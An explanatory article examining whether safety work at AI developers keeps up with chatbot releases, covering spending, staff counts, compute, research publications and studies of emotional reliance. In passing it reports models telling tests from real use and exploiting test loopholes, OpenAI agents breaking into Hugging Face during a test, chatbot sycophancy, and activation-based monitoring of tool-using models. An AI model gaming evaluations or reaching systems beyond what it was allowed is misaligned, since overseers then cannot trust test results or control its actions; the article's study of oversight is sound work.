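# Does safety work at AI companies keep pace with the release of chatbots?

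## What would it mean for safety work to keep pace with chatbot releases?

A chatbot is a product that answers users in conversation. Today's best-known chatbots, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, run on generative AI models, which are programs that learn patterns from very large amounts of data and produce new text, images or sound. The company that trains the model is called the developer, and it usually runs the chatbot too.

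Chatbots sometimes state falsehoods, give dangerous advice or help people who mean harm. Developers do safety work to make this rarer. Some of it is safety research, which ranges from long-term questions about future systems to product safety, such as a filter for a current chatbot. Developers also test models before release, limit what the product will do, and monitor it for problems afterwards.

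Hundreds of millions of people now use these products, and developers change them often. Whether safety work keeps up is disputed. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey from a Stanford University institute, concludes that work on responsible AI, which covers safety, fairness, privacy and transparency, is "not keeping pace with the speed of AI deployment". Its reasons include a rise in reported incidents (events in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm) and the fact that developers commonly publish scores on tests of ability but seldom on tests of responsibility. The same chapter also records more safety benchmarks, company policies and government safety institutes.

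This evidence mostly covers harm reported in the news and results that companies disclosed. But a company could test a great deal and publish none of it, and incidents would rise with use even if chatbots stayed equally safe. A more direct answer requires comparing the safety work itself with the releases, and to do that we need to know roughly at what stage of a release the work happens.

### From model to chatbot

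The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 experts, distinguishes a model from the system around it. OpenAI's GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that connects several models to a chat window, web access and other software. Testing the model alone can therefore overstate or understate the product's risks. A filter in the product may block an answer that the model would give, while web access may feed bad material to a model that did well in the laboratory.

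Developers start by collecting an immense number of examples, largely from the internet, and cleaning them. They can remove harmful content or dangerous knowledge at this stage. Next comes pre-training, which runs on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months and produces a base model with broad knowledge. In post-training, developers shape that model for its purpose. One common method rewards the answers that human raters prefer, and developers can use it to teach a model to refuse dangerous requests. Bengio and colleagues write that developers typically alternate between post-training and testing until the model meets their specifications.

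Pre-release evaluation covers a model's abilities, behaviour and safeguards. Safeguards are measures that limit harm in use, such as trained refusals, filters, age checks and account bans. Evaluation includes red-teaming, in which people or programs try to make the system behave harmfully. Many developers have a safety framework, a written policy on which risks they test for and what they will do when a model reaches a danger threshold. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. Developers publish test results in a system card alongside the model. Evaluation can also change a launch, as it did in 2025 when several companies could not rule out that a new model would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons and added safeguards before releasing it.

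Release means making the model or product available to the public, while internal deployment means using it inside the company. After release, developers monitor how people use the chatbot and what effects it has. They fix problems by changing the surrounding software or training the existing model a little further.

Developers can update chatbots quickly, so the chatbot that people use in June may differ from the one that testers examined in March, even if the name is the same. A silent update is such a change that the developer does not publicly disclose with a named version and date. Silent updates also complicate independent audits (examinations by a body that the company does not control), because an auditor's findings hold only for the version the auditor saw.

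The stages overlap in practice, and for some developers this is deliberate policy. They release systems in steps, an approach called iterative deployment, and use what they learn from each step to make the next one safer.

### The first mass releases

Large companies had chatbots before ChatGPT and were wary of them. Microsoft quickly withdrew one named Tay after users prompted it to give racist replies. Google announced Meena in 2020 but judged it too risky to release, according to three people with knowledge of the decision. *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*, an April 2023 New York Times investigation reprinted by Communications Today, reports their account.

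OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. It had a million users within five days, and the bank UBS estimated about 100 million monthly users in January 2023, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site. That month, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) reported that Meta employees were sharing memos that urged faster approval of AI products. It also cited a New York Times report that Google had proposed a "green lane" to shorten its assessment of potential harms. Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine in February. Google opened its own, Bard, to some users on 21 March.

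Staff at both companies had objected, The New York Times reported, based on accounts from 15 current and former employees and internal documents. At Microsoft, ethicists and other employees warned about ten months before Bard's release that the technology behind the planned chatbot could flood Facebook groups with disinformation and degrade critical thinking. At Google, two reviewers recommended blocking Bard's launch. Their director, Jen Gennai, removed the recommendation from the document and played down the risks, according to two people familiar with the process. Gennai disputed this, telling the newspaper that reviewers were not supposed to weigh in on whether to proceed because Bard was an experiment, and that she had added risks to the document.

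Google had also asked employees to try Bard. One called it "a pathological liar", and another found that its suggestions for landing a plane regularly led to a crash, according to *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a Bloomberg report reprinted by Insurance Journal and based on interviews with 18 current and former workers. A third tester, whom 9to5Google quoted from the same report, wrote that Bard was "worse than useless: please do not launch". Other employees thought that the safety checks worked and that Bard was safer than competing chatbots, according to InsideHook's summary of the report.

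Both companies told the New York Times that they had limited the first releases and built filters against hate speech and obviously harmful content. Unhappy employees are also more likely than contented ones to talk to reporters, so the interviews cannot show how common the objections were. They do show that people at Google tested the product, found serious faults and reported them before launch, and that Google launched it anyway. The complaint was more that test results could not delay the launch than that tests were missing.

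Sam Schillace, a technology executive at Microsoft, took the opposite view in an internal email that March. He wrote that it would be an "absolutely fatal error" to worry at that moment about "things that can be fixed later", because the first company to market wins in the long run and its lead may be only weeks. His argument depends on the company finding faults quickly after launch and being able to fix them later.

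### Growth in use

Since then, the number of people a fault can affect has grown about twelvefold. The table lists the weekly user counts OpenAI has announced for ChatGPT. The figures up to September 2026 come from IT之家's list, and the last comes from Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026).

| Date | Weekly users of ChatGPT |
|---|---|
| November 2023 | 100 million |
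| August 2024 | 200 million |
| December 2024 | 300 million |
| March 2025 | 500 million |
| October 2025 | 800 million |
| February 2026 | more than 900 million |
| August 2026 | more than 1 billion |
| September 2026 | 1.2 billion |
| December 2026 | more than 1.2 billion |

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave the 1.2 billion figure at the company's developer conference on 29 September, which Engadget covered live in *OpenAI Dev Day 2026* (2026). All these figures come from OpenAI. They are for weekly users, so they are not directly comparable with UBS's estimate of 100 million *monthly* users in early 2023.

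People now use ChatGPT for different things, and OpenAI's products can do more, but a count of users doesn't measure either change. Adam Fry, who leads the consumer product at OpenAI, told Kantrowitz, in *OpenAI*, that early users mostly wanted help with writing and code, and that over the past year they had started asking about many other topics, including finance and health. He said 250 million people use its voice features each week. In September 2026, OpenAI also introduced "dots", agents that act without a prompt. According to Mediasat, a dot can look through a user's email and calendar, sign in to websites with the user's permission, and pay for purchases once the user confirms each one.

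### Four measures of pace

A developer falls behind on resources when the safety work it needs to do grows faster than the money, staff and computing power it gives to that work. The signs would be a growing backlog of user reports, or a new feature that nobody has time to examine. Cuts to safety teams, such as Microsoft's layoff of its Ethics and Society group in March 2023, are a warning sign but not proof, because other teams may take over the work. Microsoft said at the time that hundreds of its employees still worked on ethics.

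Coverage of risks is how closely the harms that a developer studies and tests for match the harms that its chatbot can cause. A larger budget does not guarantee better coverage, since a company can spend the whole increase on a single danger. Coverage falls behind when a product gains an ability or a new group of users and the developer does not add tests. An agent that can spend money, for example, needs tests that a chatbot for drafting letters did not. A developer can also know of a risk without covering it. Before Bard's launch, Gennai's team had written that chatbots could hurt users who become emotionally attached to them. Covering that risk also requires measuring how often the harm happens and testing whether a safeguard prevents it.

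Testing time runs from the day testers get a nearly final version of a model to the day of its release. If this period shrinks while models gain abilities, that is a sign that safety work is falling behind, but it can also fall behind when the period stays the same. Bengio and colleagues report that reliable testing before release has become harder, because models more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. Three weeks of testing may therefore give less assurance than it once did. Testing time is also of little use if the findings arrive too late to change the launch, or if, as the two reviewers at Google found, nobody has to act on them.

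The fourth measure, speed of detection and response, covers the time from the first harm until the company notices it, and from then until a remedy works. As use grows, the company has to act faster to keep the number of people harmed from rising. Suppose a fault harms one user in a million each week, and the company takes a week to find and fix it. The fault would harm 100 people if the chatbot had 100 million weekly users, and 1,200 if it had 1.2 billion. To keep the total at 100 with the larger number of users, the company would have to find and fix the fault in 14 hours.

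A developer can do well on one measure and badly on another, and strength on one can partly make up for weakness on another. For example, fixing faults quickly makes up for short testing when a chatbot gives the wrong opening time for a museum, but not when its advice gets a diver killed.

### Why spending per user can mislead

Safety spending per user is too simple a measure of whether safety work is keeping pace. For example, a hypothetical developer might spend $100 million a year on safety when it has 100 million users, or one dollar each. If its spending doubled while its users grew twelvefold, it would spend $200 million on 1.2 billion people, or about 17 cents each. Spending per user would look as if it had collapsed, to a sixth of the earlier figure, even though total spending had doubled.

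Keeping pace may mean different things for different kinds of safety work, because only some of that work grows with the number of users. For example, discovering a training method that stops a model from encouraging self-harm takes the same effort whether the chatbot has a hundred users or a billion, and once the developer builds the method into the model, it protects all of them. But reviewing conversations can take more work as the number of users grows. If the company checks the same share of conversations, and each person talks to the chatbot as much as before, twelve times the users means twelve times the work.

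Let *s* be the share of the original budget that went to work of the second kind. When users grow by a factor *g*, the budget that keeps safety work at its old level grows by a factor of

(1 − *s*) + *s* × *g*

With *g* = 12, this comes to 1 + 11*s*. If review took a fifth of the original budget, the developer now needs 3.2 times as much money, so doubling the budget leaves it well short. If review took a twentieth, the developer needs only 1.55 times as much, and doubling is more than enough. Doubling is exactly enough when *s* is one-eleventh, or about 9 percent. Spending per user is the right measure only when *s* is 1, meaning that all safety work grows in step with use.

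The formula is crude. Software can review conversations far more cheaply than people can, but agents that act all day produce more to check per user. Research also has to be repeated, because a method that worked on one model may fail on the next, and every new model or feature needs its own evaluation. Those costs grow with the number of releases rather than the number of users, so a company with a steady audience can still fall behind by releasing more often.

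Safety research also becomes more valuable as a chatbot gains users, even if the research costs the same. A finding that prevents one serious injury a year per million users prevents 100 a year among 100 million users and 1,200 among 1.2 billion. A growing developer with a flat research budget may therefore be keeping its chatbot as safe as before while passing up research that has become much more valuable.

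## How much do the companies spend on safety?

No AI developer is known to publish an audited figure for what it spends on safety, partly because companies sort costs by what the money buys, such as salaries or computing power, and safety work uses both. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry's finances, has broken down the spending of Anthropic and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, into computing for research, computing for running the products, staff, and other costs. A safety researcher's salary falls under staff and her experiments under research computing, alongside those of people who make the models more capable.

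The other reason is that people disagree about what to count. A narrow definition covers only research on how to understand and control AI systems. A wider one adds product safety, such as filters and the staff who run them, and perhaps computer security. Some announcements use the term even more broadly. On 3 September 2026 OpenAI committed $1 billion to help water utilities, power grids and other essential services defend themselves against cyberattacks, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny*. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* (2026) notes that the commitment is credit for OpenAI's own products, which the company wants recipients to use up within six months. The credit may prevent a good deal of harm, but it does not make ChatGPT's answers safer, and it probably costs OpenAI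 less than $1 billion to provide.

Without a budget line, outsiders have to work from substitutes: the money that companies do disclose, their computing power, their staff and their publications.

### Money

The table gives Epoch AI's breakdown in millions of US dollars.

| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January to September 2025 | Z.ai, January to June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing for research | 4,100 | 142 | 183 |
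| Computing for running the products | 2,700 | 38 | 9 |
| Staff | 2,900 (with other costs) | 48 | 72 |
| Other costs | included above | 86 | 48 |
| Total | 9,700 | 314 | 312 |

MiniMax and Z.ai had to publish detailed accounts when they listed their shares in January 2026. The Anthropic figures are based on press reports of the company's own projections, and Epoch AI calls its estimates for Anthropic somewhat speculative.

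Anthropic's spending on computing is growing about fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. If its safety budget doubled every year, the ratio of safety spending to computing spending would still halve each year. The company would be putting most of its new money elsewhere, but safety work would not necessarily be falling behind, because some of it costs the same however large the company gets.

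The safety money that outsiders can trace consists largely of grants. In its survey answers for the nonprofit Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine developers, OpenAI described a $2 million programme that funds independent research on AI and mental health. The programme drew more than 1,000 applications. OpenAI spent about $5 billion, or 2,500 times as much, on computing for research and development in 2024, according to *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026). The grants are a small part of OpenAI's safety spending, so the ratio doesn't describe its total safety spending, but the number of applications suggests that outside researchers could have used more funding.

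The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit side of OpenAI, made a much larger pledge in October 2025, committing $25 billion to health and "technical solutions to AI resilience". The second area includes independent testing, industry standards and basic safety research. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that on 24 March 2026 the Foundation promised to invest at least the first $1 billion within twelve months. Only part of this is for safety, because AI resilience is one of three priority programmes the Foundation now lists on its website. If each got a third of the first billion, AI resilience would receive about $330 million, or about 7 percent of what OpenAI spent on research computing in 2024. The Foundation has not promised an equal split, so the real figure could be much higher or lower.

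It is uncertain how much of the billion the Foundation has paid out. A December 2026 article on Sina Finance puts the Foundation's approved grants in the first eight months of 2026 at $1 billion, with several hundred million dollars already paid. However, the article carries a notice that AI generated it from public information, and it gives no separate amount for AI resilience. It puts the Foundation's grants for 2025 at about $41 million, nearly all of it for 208 American community nonprofits. OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) announced a second round of that programme on 1 October 2026, with $50 million for 163 organisations. The recipients provide community services, run arts programmes or support local journalism, and they may spend the money as they see fit. The Foundation could therefore keep its promise in full without making clear how much safety research it has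 paid for.

### Computing power

Researchers need large numbers of chips to train and test models, so even a good safety team can't do much with too few. Denain and Wu estimate that only about a tenth of the $5 billion OpenAI spent on research computing in 2024 went into the final training of models it released. The rest paid for experiments, artificial training data, basic research and other work. Safety research would be part of that remainder, but companies rarely disclose how they divide their computing power.

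In 2023, OpenAI promised to use 20 percent of its computing power on research into keeping future, much more capable systems under control. It set up a "Superalignment" team for this work, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. Within a year, the company had dissolved the team and both leaders had left. This account comes from *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, a column by Parmy Olson of Bloomberg Opinion that Mint reprinted. Olson doesn't say how much computing power the team had received by then. OpenAI could have moved the work and the chips to other teams, or it could have dropped much of the plan. There is no public record of how it allocates chips, so outsiders can't confirm that it delivered the 20 percent.

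In August 2026, OpenAI announced tighter controls on its research in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, after its agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. The controls include automatic monitoring of models that use tools. Small detectors check the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text and pass suspicious cases to AI investigators. The monitoring adds an estimated 20 percent to the computing used by the activity it covers, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

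OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing used by the activity it monitors, but headlines made the figure sound bigger. Constantin (2026) left the monitored activity out of the title, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, and a headline on the Spanish technology site Xataka gave the figure as "20% of their resources". The article under that headline, *Qué significa que las empresas de IA estén teniendo problemas de alineación*, clarifies that OpenAI did not say it devotes a fifth of its chips, budget or researchers to safety. If the monitored activity took up a tenth of all OpenAI's computing, for example, monitoring it would add only 2 percent to the total.

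The two figures also cover different things. The 2023 promise was for research into an unsolved problem, while the 2026 figure is the running cost of a safeguard, and it rises and falls with how much the company uses its models. It is still a substantial expense, and the other August measures cost money too. Help Net Security reports that the stricter security standards took substantial engineering work and caused "significant costs and delays" to OpenAI's research. Most of this would not show up in a count of safety researchers.

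### Staff

The best-known estimate of safety staffing is also Olson's, from her March 2026 Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (Olson, 2026). When the companies declined to tell her how many people they had working on safety, she turned to Glass.ai, a London business-intelligence firm. It searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other online sources for people whose work included making AI follow human values, keeping it secure, or stopping it from harming users' mental health.

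Glass.ai found 373 people who worked full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI. The four companies had more than 11,000 employees between them, so this is at most 3.4 percent.

The estimate could be too high or too low. Glass.ai probably missed people whose profiles don't describe what they do, but it deliberately included doubtful cases, such as fellows on temporary contracts and people who take part in bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting faults. Job titles can also mislead. Marketing Brew's *AI brands are hiring to reshape narratives around safety* found that, after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI advertised for people to explain its safety work to the public. One of these jobs was on the company's Intelligence and Investigations team, so a web search could easily count the person hired as safety staff.

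Anthropic accounted for 119 of the 373 safety staff. It had roughly 2,000 employees, according to Olson's *Anthropic has roughly 2,000 employees* (2026), a repost of her column from the month before, so about 6 percent of its staff worked on safety. Anthropic said it launched more than 30 products and features that January. That is about four safety staff per launch that month, and some of the 119 do long-term research unrelated to launches. Many new features are harmless and need little review, but a team of this size would be spread thin if each one needed a careful look.

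With Epoch AI's figures, the headcount can be turned into a very rough estimate of money. Suppose safety staff cost Anthropic as much per head as everyone else. Six percent of the $2.9 billion for staff and other costs is about $170 million, or a little under 2 percent of the company's total spending in 2025. Their computing comes on top:

- If safety staff used 6 percent of the research computing, in line with their numbers, safety would cost about $420 million in all, or just over 4 percent of total spending.
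- If they used 20 percent of it, the share that OpenAI once promised, the total would be about $1 billion, or 10 percent.

These calculations combine a headcount from early 2026 with spending from 2025 and leave out the cost of running safeguards in the product, so they shouldn't be read as an estimate of what Anthropic actually spends on safety. But they do show how little can be inferred from the headcount alone. The same 119 people could account for 2 percent of the company's spending or 10 percent, depending on how many chips they get. Anthropic could remove most of that uncertainty by publishing that number.

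The Future of Life Institute asked companies in a survey to list their technical safety teams, separate product safety from long-term research, and give the approximate number of full-time technical staff on each team. Z.ai answered "10+", all in a Safety Center that works on product safety. OpenAI listed areas such as dangerous-capability evaluations and interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model), and Anthropic and Meta named teams, but none of the three gave numbers. xAI did not answer the survey, and the reviewers found "no evidence of a meaningful safety team" there, according to the index's summary of their findings.

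The number of safety staff a company reports can depend heavily on how it defines safety work. Z.ai reported more than ten technical safety staff under a broad definition, but none under one limited to long-term research.

The difference is larger at OpenAI. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, a worldwide count of technical safety researchers, put OpenAI's number at 15. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, an anonymous web page about Olson's column, attributes about 200 of the 373 to OpenAI. Olson's column doesn't contain this split, so the figure needs confirmation. If that figure is right, and assuming for simplicity that OpenAI had 4,000 employees, safety staff would be 0.4 percent of the workforce on the narrow count and 5 percent on the wide one. Product safety probably explains much of the gap, but Glass.ai also counted security staff and temporary fellows, and the two counts are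 from different years.

Both numbers can be useful. The narrow one is better for judging whether OpenAI is preparing for much more capable systems. But the people who build ChatGPT's filters matter at least as much to its safety today, and leaving them out would make the company look worse than it is.

#### What the companies reply

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic told Olson that her estimates were too low. Anthropic said that safety was part of all its key teams' work, "not siloed into one function", and that the figure of 119 "materially understates" how many people work on reducing risk as their day job. Google DeepMind said it had an "extensive team" across the company, and OpenAI said its teams were large and growing. xAI did not respond.

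Some safety work is done by people whose job titles don't show it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes safety measures at every stage, from sealed-off environments during research to protection against misuse after release. Much of this work is ordinary engineering. The engineers who rebuilt OpenAI's research systems in August spent weeks on safety work, but Glass.ai could not have known that from their job titles.

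Small teams can also achieve a lot. Olson mentions that one person was the main author of the 84-page "constitution" that Anthropic uses to guide Claude's behaviour, and that about a dozen people at DeepMind did most of the protein-folding work behind a Nobel Prize. She uses these examples to argue that companies get a great deal of public credit for the work of a few employees, but they are equally good evidence that a project's headcount is a poor measure of what it achieves.

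The reply that "everyone works on safety" would be more convincing with a figure. It could describe a company where hundreds of engineers spend half their time on safety, or one where they each take a short course once a year. The three companies rejected Olson's numbers but declined to provide their own. Z.ai, whose safety team is far smaller, did give a rough count.

#### When a team closes

Dissolved teams get more attention than headcounts because a team's closure has a clear date. OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team the year after Microsoft's layoffs of ethics staff. According to *The Safety Teams Keep Disappearing* (2026), a post on the anonymous blog Intelligibberish, OpenAI disbanded another group, Mission Alignment, in February 2026, and the head of Anthropic's Safeguards Research team resigned the same week.

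These events are weaker evidence about spending than they seem. A company can replace people who resign, and a closed team's work may continue elsewhere, as Microsoft said its ethics work did. OpenAI's 2026 list for the Future of Life Institute includes groups for "safety oversight & control" and for automating alignment research (alignment means getting a system to behave as its developers intend). Superalignment had a similar purpose, so OpenAI evidently still does some of this work. But when that team closed, OpenAI lost the single group with a stated claim on its chips, which made its promise harder to check.

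Hiring is another hint of where the companies are growing. Denain and Hutcheson analysed job adverts at leading developers and found that recruitment for sales and related roles had risen sharply at both OpenAI and Anthropic over a year. Companies with more customers need more salespeople, so this doesn't prove that they are neglecting safety. But their safety teams would have to grow quickly just to keep their share of the staff.

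### Publications

Judging whether safety work is keeping pace requires figures from at least two dates, so a headcount from a single month isn't enough. The companies' publications are public and dated, so they can be counted for different periods.

*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, posted in January 2026, looked for a trend in how much of the companies' published research is about safety. It collected the titles and dates of 59 posts on OpenAI's blog from 2016 to 2025, 86 on Anthropic's from 2021 to 2025, and 233 papers in Google DeepMind's index, which starts in 2023. A Gemini model estimated from each title how likely the work was to be about safety, about making models more capable, or about something else. The analysis then classified each item as safety or non-safety and fitted a curve to each company's safety share over time.

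The safety share rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at Google DeepMind, and fell at Anthropic, which has the strongest reputation for safety of the three. According to the analysis, Anthropic's drop is "very robust" and the biggest surprise in the data, but it may only mean that the company does as much safety research as before while its product teams have more to announce.

There is good reason to doubt that these trends reflect the companies' actual research, because companies seldom publish work that would help a competitor build a better model, while safety findings are easier to share. Suppose a company runs 100 research projects, 10 of them on safety, and publishes all 10 along with 10 of the other 90. Safety would make up half of its publications but only a tenth of its research. If the company then published only 5 of the other 90, the safety share of its publications would rise to two-thirds,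 although its research had not changed. OpenAI's apparent improvement could have come from publishing less of its other research.

The choice of websites also affects the count. It did not include Anthropic's separate alignment blog, where the company posts many of its safety results, so part of the fall may only reflect where Anthropic publishes them. OpenAI started its own alignment blog in December 2025. Google DeepMind publishes a lot of natural science unrelated to chatbots, which lowers its safety share compared with companies that work almost entirely on language models.

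The analysis gives every item equal weight, so a short blog post counts as much as a paper that took a large team a year. It describes this as its biggest fault and proposes using research papers from all the companies instead. That would make the comparison fairer but would still leave out unpublished work.

Technical safety research as a whole has grown. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimated that the field had 604 full-time researchers worldwide in 2025, about a quarter more than the 484 that an earlier model had predicted. That total includes universities and nonprofits and leaves out most product safety work, so the field could be growing faster than expected while the teams responsible for a particular chatbot fall behind its releases.

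## Which risks does the companies' safety research study?

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) sorted 1,178 papers on AI safety and reliability by subject to check whether companies' research neglects the harms their chatbots are most likely to cause. Researchers at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities published the papers between January 2020 and March 2025. Strauss and colleagues conclude that the companies mostly examine models before release and "severely neglect" risks that appear once people use them. Their data support only the milder conclusion that the companies had *published* little about those risks by early 2025.

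### Sorting the papers

Strauss and colleagues started with 9,439 papers on generative AI. They found most of them by searching titles and abstracts in OpenAlex, a public database of research, for terms such as "language model", "GPT" and "transformer". OpenAlex has no papers from Anthropic and its coverage of OpenAI is patchy, so they added research from the two companies' websites, leaving out system cards and product announcements.

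To find the safety papers, Strauss and colleagues first searched for 23 words and phrases, such as "safety", "bias", "testing" and "trust", which removed about half the papers. Many of these words are common in papers unrelated to safety, so they then used a language model from OpenAI to screen the rest, which removed about two-thirds of them. The model sorted each remaining paper into one of eight categories based on its title and abstract. Strauss and colleagues don't report how often human readers agreed with the model. They also name the model differently in different places, so it would be hard to repeat the exercise exactly.

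Many papers have authors from several institutions, and the study divides credit for each paper equally among its authors. If two of a paper's four authors work at OpenAI, the company gets credit for half a paper. This reduces the companies' total from 383 safety papers to 255.

After this adjustment, Google DeepMind accounts for 969 of the companies' 1,527 papers on generative AI, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, accounts for 64. The results for "companies" therefore reflect Google DeepMind's research much more than OpenAI's.

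### Before and after release

The companies' safety papers fall mainly into two categories, alignment and testing, and both grew quickly. Few papers dealt with AI agents or the effects of products in use. Only four papers in the database, which also covers universities, dealt with moderation and filtering, although filters are among a chatbot's main safeguards.

The categories exaggerate the split between research on problems before and after release. Each paper could go into only one category, and the alignment category is labelled "pre-deployment". Some research on sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily, ended up there even though people encounter the problem in everyday use. Strauss and colleagues therefore counted papers on sycophancy and persuasion separately. They also had two language models re-examine the testing papers, and found that roughly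 15 to 35 percent dealt substantively with problems after release.

Safety researchers outside the companies also rarely study chatbots in use. *Whose Safety?* (2026) examined 2,182 safety papers from 2020 to 2025, by authors of all kinds, and found that 0.8 percent drew on systems in use and about 1 percent studied people. Interpretability, red-teaming and alignment training made up 72 percent. University researchers can seldom see how people use chatbots, but the companies have records of it.

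Strauss and colleagues attribute the gap partly to commercial pressure and partly to a preoccupation with existential risk, the possibility that AI could destroy humanity. The second explanation fits the origins of alignment research better than its current content. Only 1.3 percent of the papers in *Whose Safety?* dealt with scheming by AI systems, keeping them under control, dangerous capabilities or biological risks. However, that sample comes almost entirely from technical conferences and journals, and companies often publish such work on their own websites.

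#### Has work on bias declined?

The study also found that company research on ethics and bias has declined, leaving the subject to universities. Bias here means unjustified differences in how a model treats people, for example by race, gender or income. But *Brainrot* (2026) found that discrimination and hate speech were still among the main safety topics, both in large technology companies' initiatives and at leading AI conferences.

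Both findings could be right. *Brainrot* counts discrimination and hate speech together, and a company can put great effort into stopping slurs without checking whether its chatbot gives women worse career advice. Strauss and colleagues also observe that companies increasingly treat bias as part of a model's personality, to be corrected before release. A classifier could easily label a paper about such corrections as alignment research. Company research on bias has probably narrowed, but the paper counts can't show that it has stopped.

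### What the 4 percent measures

According to the study, only 4 percent of company papers on generative AI (67 of 1,527) and 6 percent of university papers (217 of 3,578) address high-risk subjects such as medicine, finance, persuasion and misinformation. The totals include papers that only try to make models more capable, so these percentages are not shares of safety research.

The main table is also confusing, because its "all generative AI" row evidently leaves out the safety papers. The table lists 383 company papers under "safety & reliability" and 2,157 under "all generative AI". For universities, the numbers are 795 and 6,104. All four add up to 9,439, the size of the whole sample, so the "all" row can't include the safety papers. Dividing 383 by 2,157 gives 18 percent, which therefore overstates safety's share of the companies' papers.

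The appendix confirms this with numbers adjusted for authorship. The companies' 255 safety papers and 1,272 other papers add up to 1,527, their total elsewhere in the study, and the university numbers add up in the same way. So the companies published 2,540 papers before the adjustment, about 15 percent of them on safety. After the adjustment, the share is about 17 percent, compared with 12 percent for universities.

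Roughly one in eight of the companies' safety papers, or about 32 out of 255, were on high-risk subjects. This estimate uses the percentage of papers on each subject that Strauss and colleagues count as safety research, which ranges from 18 percent for finance to 94 percent for copyright, and applies it to the company papers on that subject. The estimate is rough because the percentages combine companies and universities and a few papers appear under more than one subject. It still reflects what the companies' safety researchers were publishing on better than the 4 percent figure does.

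The table shows the number of papers on each subject, adjusted for authorship, and the rate per 1,000 papers on generative AI.

| Subject | Company papers | University papers | Companies, per 1,000 | Universities, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, including false statements and coding errors | 24 | 28 | 16 | 8 |
| Medicine | 9 | 53 | 6 | 15 |
| Finance | 9 | 36 | 6 | 10 |
| Misinformation | 8 | 53 | 5 | 15 |
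| Disclosure and auditing | 7 | 15 | 5 | 4 |
| Persuasion, sycophancy and related behaviour | 6 | 16 | 4 | 4 |
| Advertising and hiring | 5 | 16 | 3 | 4 |
| Copyright | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

Relative to their output, companies wrote about accuracy twice as often as universities did, but less than half as often about medicine and misinformation. This fits the commercial explanation fairly well, since customers notice wrong answers and broken code, and fixing them improves the product. The two groups hardly differed on persuasion and sycophancy, because neither wrote much about them.

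These counts depend on short lists of keywords. A paper counted as medical only if its title or abstract mentioned hospitals, clinicians or health insurance, so a study of wrong drug doses that used only the words "patients" and "doctors" would not be counted. The finance search was too broad, because it counted any paper that mentioned finance, whether or not the paper was about a risk.

### How much the paper counts can show

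Unpublished work is the largest gap in the data. A developer might read complaints about its chatbot, find the fault and change a filter without anyone writing a paper. Strauss and colleagues acknowledge that companies revise their models in response to user reports, and argue that competition and the fear of lawsuits discourage publication. If they are right, paper counts will understate work on harm after release more than other safety work, because a study showing that a chatbot had hurt its users could be used in a lawsuit. The data also exclude system cards, one of the places where developers discuss risks such as persuasion.

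General alignment research may also prevent harm in use, even when it doesn't mention a particular use. A training method that teaches a model to admit when it is unsure could help both someone asking about a drug and someone choosing a pension. But general methods can also make a chatbot worse. Strauss and colleagues cite a finding by Sharma and colleagues that models tend to prefer well-written, agreeable answers to better ones, probably because the people whose ratings trained them did too. A developer has to look at real use to find out which effect a method has had.

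Strauss and colleagues' data end in March 2025, and OpenAI has since published several studies of real use. The new studies add considerably to the research on emotional reliance, where Strauss and colleagues had found no company or university paper on addiction or on relationships with chatbots. They add much less on medicine, finance and persuasion.

### Emotional reliance

In spring 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab reported on two connected studies of how ChatGPT affects its users' emotional lives. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the first, a randomised trial in which 981 participants agreed to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined a way of communicating (text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally engaging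 voice) with a type of topic (personal, impersonal or freely chosen). Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and compulsive use.

People who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended the trial lonelier, more dependent and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. That doesn't show the extra time caused the harm. The trial assigned people a type of chatbot and a topic, but they chose how long to talk beyond the minimum, and someone having a bad month might well talk for longer. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so the season could explain the small average fall in loneliness over the four weeks.

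Voice users reported less loneliness and dependence than text users who spent the same amount of time with the chatbot, though the advantage faded with heavy use. The comparison may make voice look better than it is, because adjusting for time leaves out any harm that a voice does by keeping people talking longer. People with the engaging voice talked for an average of 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 minutes for text users.

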